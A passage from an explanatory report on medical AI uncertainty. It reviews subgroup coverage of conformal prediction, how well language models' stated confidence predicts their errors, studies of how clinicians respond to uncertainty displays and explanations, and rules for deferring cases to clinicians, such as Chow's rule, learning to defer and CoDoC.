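A method can have 90% coverage overall but 92% in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the rest (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%). A hospital that checked only the overall figure would conclude that the method was working as intended.

Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to images of seven skin conditions. The method met its overall coverage target, but only because coverage was higher than promised for ordinary moles. Coverage was below the target for melanoma and the other five conditions.

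In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast brain and memory measurements in two Alzheimer's studies and put a conformal range around each forecast, meant to contain the true value a set percentage of the time. In 57 of 68 checks, a standard method fell short of its target in a high-risk group. In one study, ranges with a 90% target contained the true value for only 83% of visits by patients with the most severe symptoms. Groups at high clinical risk fell short by an average of 6 percentage points, while groups defined by age, sex, education or race met the target on average. A fairness check limited to demographics could have missed most of the problem.

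Calibrating each group separately makes the guarantee apply within each group, but it takes a lot of data. A 90% target needs at least 9 past patients in the group, and a 95% target needs 19. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the set includes every diagnosis. Even with 9 patients, the true coverage would be below 72% about one time in twenty. If a group makes up a tenth of all patients, a hospital would need about 990 confirmed diagnoses to calibrate on 99 patients from that group.

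Separate calibration can reduce coverage when a group is small. Zhong and colleagues calibrated separately for people with two copies of a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's. There were so few of them that coverage was 58% against a target of 95%, while a single calibration for everyone had covered 96%. Combining the two methods and pooling more of the data brought coverage to 93%, with ranges about a third wider than those from the single calibration.

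Someone also has to define the groups in advance, which is impossible when nobody can describe the groups on which the AI performs poorly. Calibrating around each patient would avoid this, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that doing so often produced larger and less stable prediction sets on hospital data. Zhong and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions.

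The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the ones used for calibration. If the group with 72% coverage grew from 10% to 30% of patients, overall coverage would fall to 86% even if the model stayed the same. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumour detector on tissue images from three clinics and found that it missed its coverage target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target. A hospital would have to collect its own images for this, and probably collect more after changing scanners.

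### How well does a language model's confidence predict its errors?

Language models write text, so a diagnosis doesn't automatically come with a probability. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. Some use the probabilities of the words in the answer, but these also depend on wording, and specialised medical terms can distort them. Others repeat the question and check how much the answers agree. One of these, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same, and then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, known as its stated confidence.

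Some of the best recent evidence comes from three papers. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on exam questions and difficult published cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model's stated confidence on descriptions of patients with joint and immune diseases. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared the stated confidence of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with agreement among eight of its answers. All the questions were multiple choice.

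| Model | Questions | Measure | AUROC | Errors among the most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,373 exam questions, some unanswerable | Stated confidence | 0.80 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 915 difficult cases | Stated confidence | 0.77 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52 rheumatology cases | Stated confidence | 0.87 | 0 of 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam questions | Stated confidence | 0.59 | Not reported |
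| Qwen3-8B | Exam questions | Agreement | 0.68 | 13% |

For GPT-6 Sol, the most confident answers are those with a stated confidence of at least 90%. For agreement, they are the unanimous ones.

Models' stated confidence seems to have become a better guide to their accuracy. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and found that their stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. One model rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence is much more informative, but it was still at least 90% for 93% of its answers to the exam questions, including 180 of its 237 wrong answers.

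Many of the errors were on questions that had no answer. For 162 questions the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", for example because they asked about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol picked that option 8.6% of the time, so these questions account for about 148 of its errors, including at least 91 of the 180 confident ones. Mentioning in the prompt that some questions might be unanswerable might help. In earlier research, the older GPT-4o chose the option for 4% of such questions with an ordinary prompt, and for 44% to 52% with this warning.

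Real patients also present questions that the available information can't settle. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that is 98% confident of appendicitis when given stomach pain, nausea and fever, before the patient has mentioned his diarrhoea. The diagnosis fits the symptoms known so far but is premature. In 18 of the rheumatology study's 70 cases, the list of diagnoses left out the right one. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave a wrong diagnosis a probability of 90% or more in at least one of those cases.

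Answers given the same probability can have different error rates depending on the model and the task. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give each option a probability without writing any text. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the models' error rates ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. Jev, the model with the 1.7% error rate, got 1.5% of its most confident answers wrong on rheumatology exam questions, but 2 of 13 wrong on the rheumatology cases.

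A model's confidence seems least useful where doctors are also unsure. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* had a language model predict which patients would develop a dangerous loss of blood flow after a brain bleed. Its average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses well overall, with an AUROC of 0.88. But its confidence was too high in cases with conflicting evidence, where the model's errors clustered.

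Irrelevant details can also affect how well an AI's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which AUROC measures. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither mattered. Some of these additions lowered one medical model's AUROC by 3 to 4 points, while GPT-5.1's AUROC rose. An AI's estimates of its own doubt can therefore be more reliable in some cases than in others, just as its diagnoses can.

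Agreement among repeated answers is a poor sign of correctness when a model has learned something false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which covers general questions, found that semantic entropy barely separated right from wrong answers about common misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.58. In the experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang, the small model gave the same answer all eight times to each of 746 exam questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a harder test meant for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

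The three researchers then challenged the unanimous answers by having the model search for evidence against its own answer and answer again with that evidence in view. In one version of the test, it changed 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. But there were 646 right answers, so it changed about 23 right answers and only 12 wrong ones. If each change were treated as a warning, most of the warnings would be false, as with sepsis alerts.

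## Do clinicians decide better when they see the AI's uncertainty?

Clinicians sometimes decide better when they see the AI's uncertainty, but most studies either found no clear gain in accuracy or didn't measure it. Seeing the uncertainty does change how much clinicians trust the AI and how long they spend on a case. The clearest improvement was in the trial described earlier in which physicians saw a traffic light for each of ChatGPT's answers, along with its accuracy on a benchmark. That trial had 72 participants, while the other clinician studies designed to test such displays each had between 5 and 28.

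### Ways of showing doubt

If an AI gives a 62% probability that a shadow on a chest X-ray is a tumour, software could show this uncertainty in several ways.

| Display | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Tumour: 62%" |
| Category | An amber light |
| Prediction set | "Tumour or scar" |
| Image map | Colour over the doubtful part of the image |
| Worded hedge | "This may be a tumour, but I'm not sure" |

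A good display makes clinicians' reliance on the AI better calibrated, but how much they say they trust the AI is a poor measure of whether the display has worked. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely in which physicians agreed with the AI more while reporting less trust in it. The AI in that experiment was always right, so the increased agreement was an improvement.

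### Percentages

Adding a percentage to an AI's finding doesn't necessarily make it more useful. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists looked for lung growths on 140 X-rays, with no AI and with three versions of the AI's output.

| Display | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
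| Text, confidence score and marked image | 0.80 |

Only the text-only version differed significantly from no AI. Text with a score lowered the AUROC by as much as text alone raised it, but the drop was far from significant, so the results with the score must have varied much more. This is weak evidence that the score did harm, and there is none that it helped. Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version that showed everything, so a hospital that followed its radiologists' preference would have chosen a display with no measured benefit.

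Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's suggestion. Later stages added percentages, the tumour's location, and areas marked with high or low confidence. The AI was right 81% of the time.

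When the AI showed low confidence scores, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis, which was roughly the intended effect. High scores increased trust but also led to over-reliance, which made diagnoses less accurate. A confident AI should be right more often, so this result suggests that some of the high scores were higher than the AI's accuracy justified. However, all the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison between displays.

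The largest body of evidence on showing clinicians percentages comes from experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists saw the AI's output as probabilities. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports that the data cover 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. As described earlier, the AI didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), many radiologists overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own, even though the researchers had told them the probabilities were well calibrated.

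That paper suggests that using a probability takes mental effort, so people under time pressure use rough rules or ignore the number. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) similarly warns that when uncertainty information is too complex, clinicians may treat the AI's output as simply correct or incorrect. But the experiments compared AI probabilities with no AI, so they can't show whether the radiologists would have done better or worse with a plain "yes" or "no".

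### Image maps and the trust they create

A coloured map of an AI's uncertainty can direct a clinician's attention to the part of an image where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested such maps with nine physicians, who reviewed an AI's outlines of infected areas on 30 spinal MRI scans. Each physician saw half the scans with a map and half without.

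| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45 seconds | 39 seconds |

It is unclear whether the extra trust was warranted, because Duan and colleagues report only the average change across all 30 scans. They chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones. Trust would have risen by 0.6 points on average if it rose by 1.1 for the 20 better outlines and fell by 0.4 for the 10 poor ones, but also if it rose by 0.6 for every outline, good or bad.

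The quality ratings are concerning because the physicians rated the outlines more highly when they saw the map, even though it doesn't change the outlines. They may simply have been impressed that the system displayed its uncertainty. The time saved is also hard to interpret, since a quicker review is risky unless the outline is good.

The uncertainty map was informative. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the uncertainty score flagged 84% of the unreliable outlines, and about 71% of the outlines it flagged were unreliable. But roughly one in ten of the outlines it passed was unreliable, and a physician who had learned to check less carefully when the map showed little uncertainty could miss those. The study didn't measure whether physicians corrected the AI's mistakes, so it provides no evidence about the accuracy of their decisions.

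Wang and colleagues measured how often experts agreed with an AI's wrong predictions about blood cells. Five medical experts each saw nine images with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

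Uncertainty scores don't prevent over-reliance, but the 40% figure doesn't show that they are useless. In half of those 30 responses, the score wrongly indicated that the AI's uncertainty was low. If most of the 12 mistakes came from that half, the experts were using the scores sensibly, but the scores were misleading. The study also had no group without scores, so we can't tell whether the experts would have accepted even more wrong predictions without them.

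The experts then saw which parts of each cell had caused the AI's doubt. They generally became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the highlighted features matched the expert's own doubts.

### Prediction sets

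The main evidence on prediction sets comes from lay people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial comparing conformal sets, which get longer when the model is less certain, with sets of a fixed size. The two kinds contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, presumably because they could tell from a set's length how doubtful the case was and because a short set left fewer wrong options.

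Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested AI advice on unfamiliar inputs. They recruited 600 people online to label everyday photographs using 1,000 possible labels. Three quarters of the photographs had heavy blur, frost or other distortions that the AI hadn't been calibrated on. Participants saw either no AI output, the AI's top answer with a percentage, its top ten answers with percentages, or a conformal set.

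| Photographs | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and distorted, longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the hard, distorted photographs, people who saw the AI's top answer and its percentage were less accurate than people who had no AI help. The top answer was almost always wrong on these photographs, and the percentages were no longer reliable. The conformal sets still contained the right answer 90% of the time, although their guarantee doesn't formally apply to distorted images. An unfamiliar scanner could cause a similar problem in a hospital, so a percentage may be especially misleading in the cases where clinicians most need it.

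Sets also had drawbacks. On easy distorted photographs, people were right 80% of the time with a set and 90% with the top answer. On hard photographs without distortion, accuracy was 74% when the sets were short and 53% when they were long. Reading dozens of labels is tiring, and people often missed the right one even when it was in the set. A clinician would usually face far fewer than 91 possible diagnoses, but a long list could still take more effort than it's worth on a busy ward.

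### Doubt within a language model's answer

A language model's answer may contain ten claims, some of them much more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied how finely software should break down the uncertainty it shows. The 192 participants were lay people with a university degree and no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also open links or search the web.

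One group saw a single bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red shading on doubtful words.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

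None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI, perhaps because an answer with only a few red words looks as if someone has checked the rest. Showing uncertainty for whole answers or for steps instead lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

Showing uncertainty figures for each step also made people less likely to check elsewhere. Those who saw the figures opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less. They seem to have used the figures in place of outside evidence. That would be a serious side effect in a clinic, because the figures don't show when a model is confidently wrong.

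Verbal hedges can work well when they appear where the AI is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 people judge whether an AI had picked the right piece in a puzzle, usually without seeing its choice. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge only where they knew the move was wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones.

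In real use, no one can mark in advance which of an AI's moves are wrong. When the researchers instead placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. That uncertainty separated right from wrong moves with an AUROC of only about 0.55. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence, described earlier, would be a much better basis for hedging, but still well short of the researchers' perfect knowledge.

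The phrasing of a hedge matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### When the AI and the clinician struggle with the same cases

Showing people an AI's confidence can calibrate their trust without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found this in a non-medical experiment in 2020. According to Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence were more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. But their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

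Suppose an AI is right in 910 of 1,000 cases. A display flags 150 cases as doubtful, and the AI is right in 90 of those, or 60%. The clinician, working alone, is also right in 60% of the flagged cases. If each case has two possible answers and the clinician's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two disagree in 48% of the flagged cases (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), which is 72 patients. The AI is right for 36 of them and the clinician for the other 36.

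Suppose a clinician used to follow the AI in every case and now ignores it in flagged cases, which changes her decision for 72 patients. She corrects 36 errors and makes 36 new ones. Her trust now matches the AI's accuracy much better, and a study of reliance would record a large effect, but she makes the right decision for the same number of patients as before.

Some cases seem to be hard for both doctors and AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors tended to have low confidence in the cases where wrong AI advice led them to a wrong decision. The AI's output was unstable in 45.8% of these cases. The doctors didn't see any measure of the AI's confidence. Seeing one might have made them more careful, but it wouldn't have told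 them the right diagnosis.

### Explanations as an alternative

An explanation could help where a percentage can't, because a clinician may spot a flaw in the reasoning. The best-known recent support is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, either unaided or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

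| | No AI | Short answer | Five diagnoses with reasons | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | – | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on matched cases | 78% | 90% | 96% | 94% |

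Radiologists had the highest overall accuracy when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right. But the AI was also more accurate in this format, so the radiologists had better advice. The last row covers only cases in which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, and on those cases step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made more of a difference, and that the advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right.

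Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a short answer. This is harder to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation, because the rate should have been lower if the reasoning had exposed the AI's mistakes.

The list of five diagnoses did worst on this measure, and prediction sets may have the same problem. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list feels complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. The comparison is rough because, depending on the format, the AI was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones.

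*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found a clearer benefit from explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its output and 79.1% with one that didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the cases with disease, so the whole gain must have come from healthy patients. Specificity was about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more disease.

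Explanations have made other clinicians more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the AI's training data.

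| | Alone | With the AI's estimate | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates with appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Appropriate reliance here means relying on the AI when its estimate was better than the clinician's, and not when it was worse. The explanations had no significant effect on average error, reliance or stated trust, but they made clinicians more confident. Some clinicians became less accurate. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but none of the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as experience, predicted which clinicians these would be. The AI's average error on its own was 9.4 days, so most of the remaining problem was under-reliance.

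*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found the same pattern among 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. An AI designed to be easy to interpret significantly raised their confidence but not their diagnostic accuracy. Extra confidence could do harm if it makes a doctor less likely to order a test or ask a colleague.

Much of the research on explanations has measured only whether clinicians say they trust the AI more. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reports that explanations increased clinicians' reported trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Higher reported trust is a poor reason to buy a system, especially since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the deliberately biased model described earlier.

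### When a display should help

A display of uncertainty should help when it predicts the AI's errors and the clinician has other evidence and time to use it. In the example above, the display predicted errors well. It flagged only 15% of cases, and these included 60 of the AI's 90 mistakes. It still did not help, because the clinician had no better information than the AI.

Suppose she can order a quick test that gives the right answer in 90% of the flagged cases. Testing all 150 patients and following the results would produce 135 right answers instead of 90 and raise overall accuracy from 91% to 95.5%. If she has time for only 50 tests, she would prevent 15 errors instead of 45.

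The other evidence could be a test result, an earlier scan, a physical examination, a colleague's opinion or something the patient says. A display that shows where the doubt comes from, as in the case of the smoker, can point the clinician to such evidence.

Having enough time is probably the hardest condition to meet. Low confidence scores made the breast clinicians slower, which is the right response but takes a lot of time if the software gives many low scores. Warnings can also arrive late, as they did for some of Penda's clinicians in Kenya, who had already explained the plan to the patient. A warning of doubt is most useful while the clinician can still examine the patient again or order another test.

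## How does selective deferral choose which cases to hand over?

Selective deferral should hand a case to a clinician when her decision is likely to prevent enough errors to justify the time it takes. The oldest rule uses only the AI's uncertainty, and newer ones also estimate where clinicians make mistakes. In tests on stored data, some rules matched or beat clinicians while giving them far fewer cases to read. But with two of five AI products for tuberculosis, no rule based on the AI's score could have helped much.

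The uncertainty displays in the previous section leave every decision to the clinician. With selective deferral, the software decides when to rely on the AI, and no clinician looks at the cases the AI answers alone.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the system should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. In a hospital, the cost of abstaining is the cost of having a clinician review the case.

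Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 10 units, a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.3. If the AI estimates the probability of disease as p, answering "no disease" has an expected loss of 10p and answering "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − p.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "no disease" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
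| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.30 | AI answers "no disease" |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Clinician |
| 40% | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Clinician |
| 80% | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | AI answers "disease" |

If p is the probability of disease, answering "no disease" has an expected loss of 10p, which exceeds the 0.3 loss of a review once p is above 3%. Answering "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which falls below 0.3 once p is above 70%. Patients with a probability between 3% and 70% therefore go to the clinician.

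The band is lopsided because missing a disease has a much higher cost than a false alarm. If both errors had a cost of 1, the formula for equal costs in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) would give a band from 30% to 70%. With the original error costs, raising the review cost narrows the band. At a review cost of 0.6 it would run from 6% to 40%, and above about 0.91 the AI would answer every case.

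The AI's probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the cutoffs, since a patient at 80% and one at 95% get the same answer. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors. Suppose the AI reports a 2% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 6%. It will clear them all without a review, at an expected loss of 0.6 per patient, which is twice the loss assigned to asking a clinician. Chow's rule therefore protects patients in a group where the AI is less reliable only if the AI's probabilities reflect that lower reliability.

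### The curve of error against cases answered

Few hospitals could say how many extra reviews they would accept to avoid missing one case of disease. Researchers therefore often plot the AI's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers, and let the hospital choose a point on the curve. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports these figures for a model tested on breast cancer data. The last two columns of the table below are derived from its results.

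| Share of cases the AI answers | Error rate on those cases | AI errors per 1,000 patients | AI's error rate on the cases added to the clinician's pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.3% | 213 | – |
| 70% | 11.4% | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 31 | 25% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 11 | 10% |

The first 300 patients are well worth handing over, because the AI would have got 44% of them wrong. When the AI's share of cases drops from 50% to 30%, the clinician gets another 200 patients, and the AI would have been right about 90% of them. Unless she is more than 90% accurate on those patients, handing them over makes the overall results worse, even though the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps continues to fall.

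Handing over cases at random would leave the error rate roughly unchanged, so random deferral is a useful comparison. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* made this comparison for software that outlines liver tumours. The software's outlines had an average overlap of only 0.37 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Handing over the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the average for the rest to 0.52. Across all deferral rates, choosing cases by confidence did far better than random deferral and almost as well as a perfect ranking.

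Part of this gain was trivial, because the software had marked no tumour in 22 of the 35 cases handed over. About two thirds of the 35 tumours were smaller than 5 millilitres. Radiologists may also find small tumours difficult, but the curve can't show this because it contains no information about clinicians.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule has the same gap, because its penalty for a review is 0.3 whether or not the clinician is good at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer to fill this gap. The paper gives the example of an AI that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to the clinician, but if the clinician is even worse at detecting such melanomas, it is better to keep the AI's doubtful answer. Conversely, the AI should hand over more of the cases that the clinician knows well.

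Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the clinician's expected error cost is the same for every patient. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring a case as

cost = α × (1 if the clinician is wrong, 0 if she is right) + β

where α is the cost of an error and β is the cost of asking her. The software can't know in advance whether she will be wrong, so it has to estimate the chance from her past decisions on similar cases.

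Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. This requires past cases with both the correct answer and a clinician's decision, which are expensive to collect. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that much of this research assumes the same expert in training and in use. A rule fitted to one radiologist's strengths could send the wrong cases to her replacement.

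### When deferral helps

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 800 cases and 60% of another 200, which it can flag as doubtful. On its own, it gets 760 + 120 = 880 right. If it hands the 200 to clinicians, the total depends on how many of those they get right.

| Clinicians' accuracy on the 200 | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 910 | +30 |
| 65% | 890 | +10 |
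| 55% | 870 | −10 |

The gain from deferring is the number of cases handed over multiplied by the clinicians' accuracy minus the AI's on those cases. The clinicians' overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on those cases. Clinicians who are right 85% of the time overall could be right in 90% of the 800 easier cases and only 65% of the others.

In every row, the AI is right in 95% of the cases it answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a hospital where deferral would make the results worse.

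Reviews also take time. If 20 reviews count as much as one error, 200 reviews count as much as 10 errors, which cancels the gain at 65%. But most hospitals would start with clinicians reading all 1,000 cases, so the main attraction would be having 800 fewer to read.

A clinician may also know something the AI doesn't that wouldn't change the decision. With the error penalties in the Chow example, and leaving reviews aside, "disease" is the answer with the lower expected penalty at any probability above 9%. Suppose the AI's probability is 40%, and a radiologist's opinion that the scan looks normal would lower it to 15%. Her opinion is informative, but 15% is still above 9%, so the patient should still be treated as if the disease were present.

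Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measured how often a radiologist's reading leaves the best decision unchanged. They used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five findings (25 pairs of radiologist and finding), and looked at the 10% of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the reading left the decision unchanged in 11% of these cases. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, it left the decision unchanged in 97%, and in 18 of the 25 pairs it never changed any decision.

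Shah and colleagues then ranked cases by how much a review was likely to improve the decision. With equal error costs and enough time to review 10% of cases, this ranking raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases with the most uncertain AI scores raised it by 7.4 points, and choosing at random by 3.9. The radiologists probably look more accurate than they are, because the "correct" answer was the majority vote of their four colleagues. The method also assumes that someone correctly combines the radiologist's opinion with the AI's probability, whereas in ordinary deferral the radiologist's decision stands.

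Most research on learning to defer has simulated the clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 findings. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

Sun and colleagues then gave the rule a third option, handing over a case and showing the radiologist the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to radiologists. A version of the rule that used only the type of finding in question did equally well, so it amounted to a fixed list of whom to ask about each finding. It is surprising that such a list could add five points when all the sources on it had about the same overall accuracy. The dataset is small, and the researchers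 had to pool several radiologists into one hypothetical reader. They got similar results on two larger datasets, but there they simulated both the AI's answers and the readings by radiologists who saw those answers.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial AI, so Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC as an add-on that needs only the AI's score. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

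1. The hospital collects past cases with the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. A few hundred are typically enough, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.
2. For each level of the score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician was right and how often the AI was. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease and false alarms.
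3. CoDoC hands over new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage.

The cases handed over are usually those with scores in a middle band, as in Chow's rule, but the edges of the band depend on the clinicians' record as well as the AI's. When there are few confirmed cancers, many bands fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC addresses this by smoothing its estimates, so that each estimate also draws on cases with similar scores. This worked better than searching for the best cutoffs on a small American dataset, but made almost no difference on large datasets.

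The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
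| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
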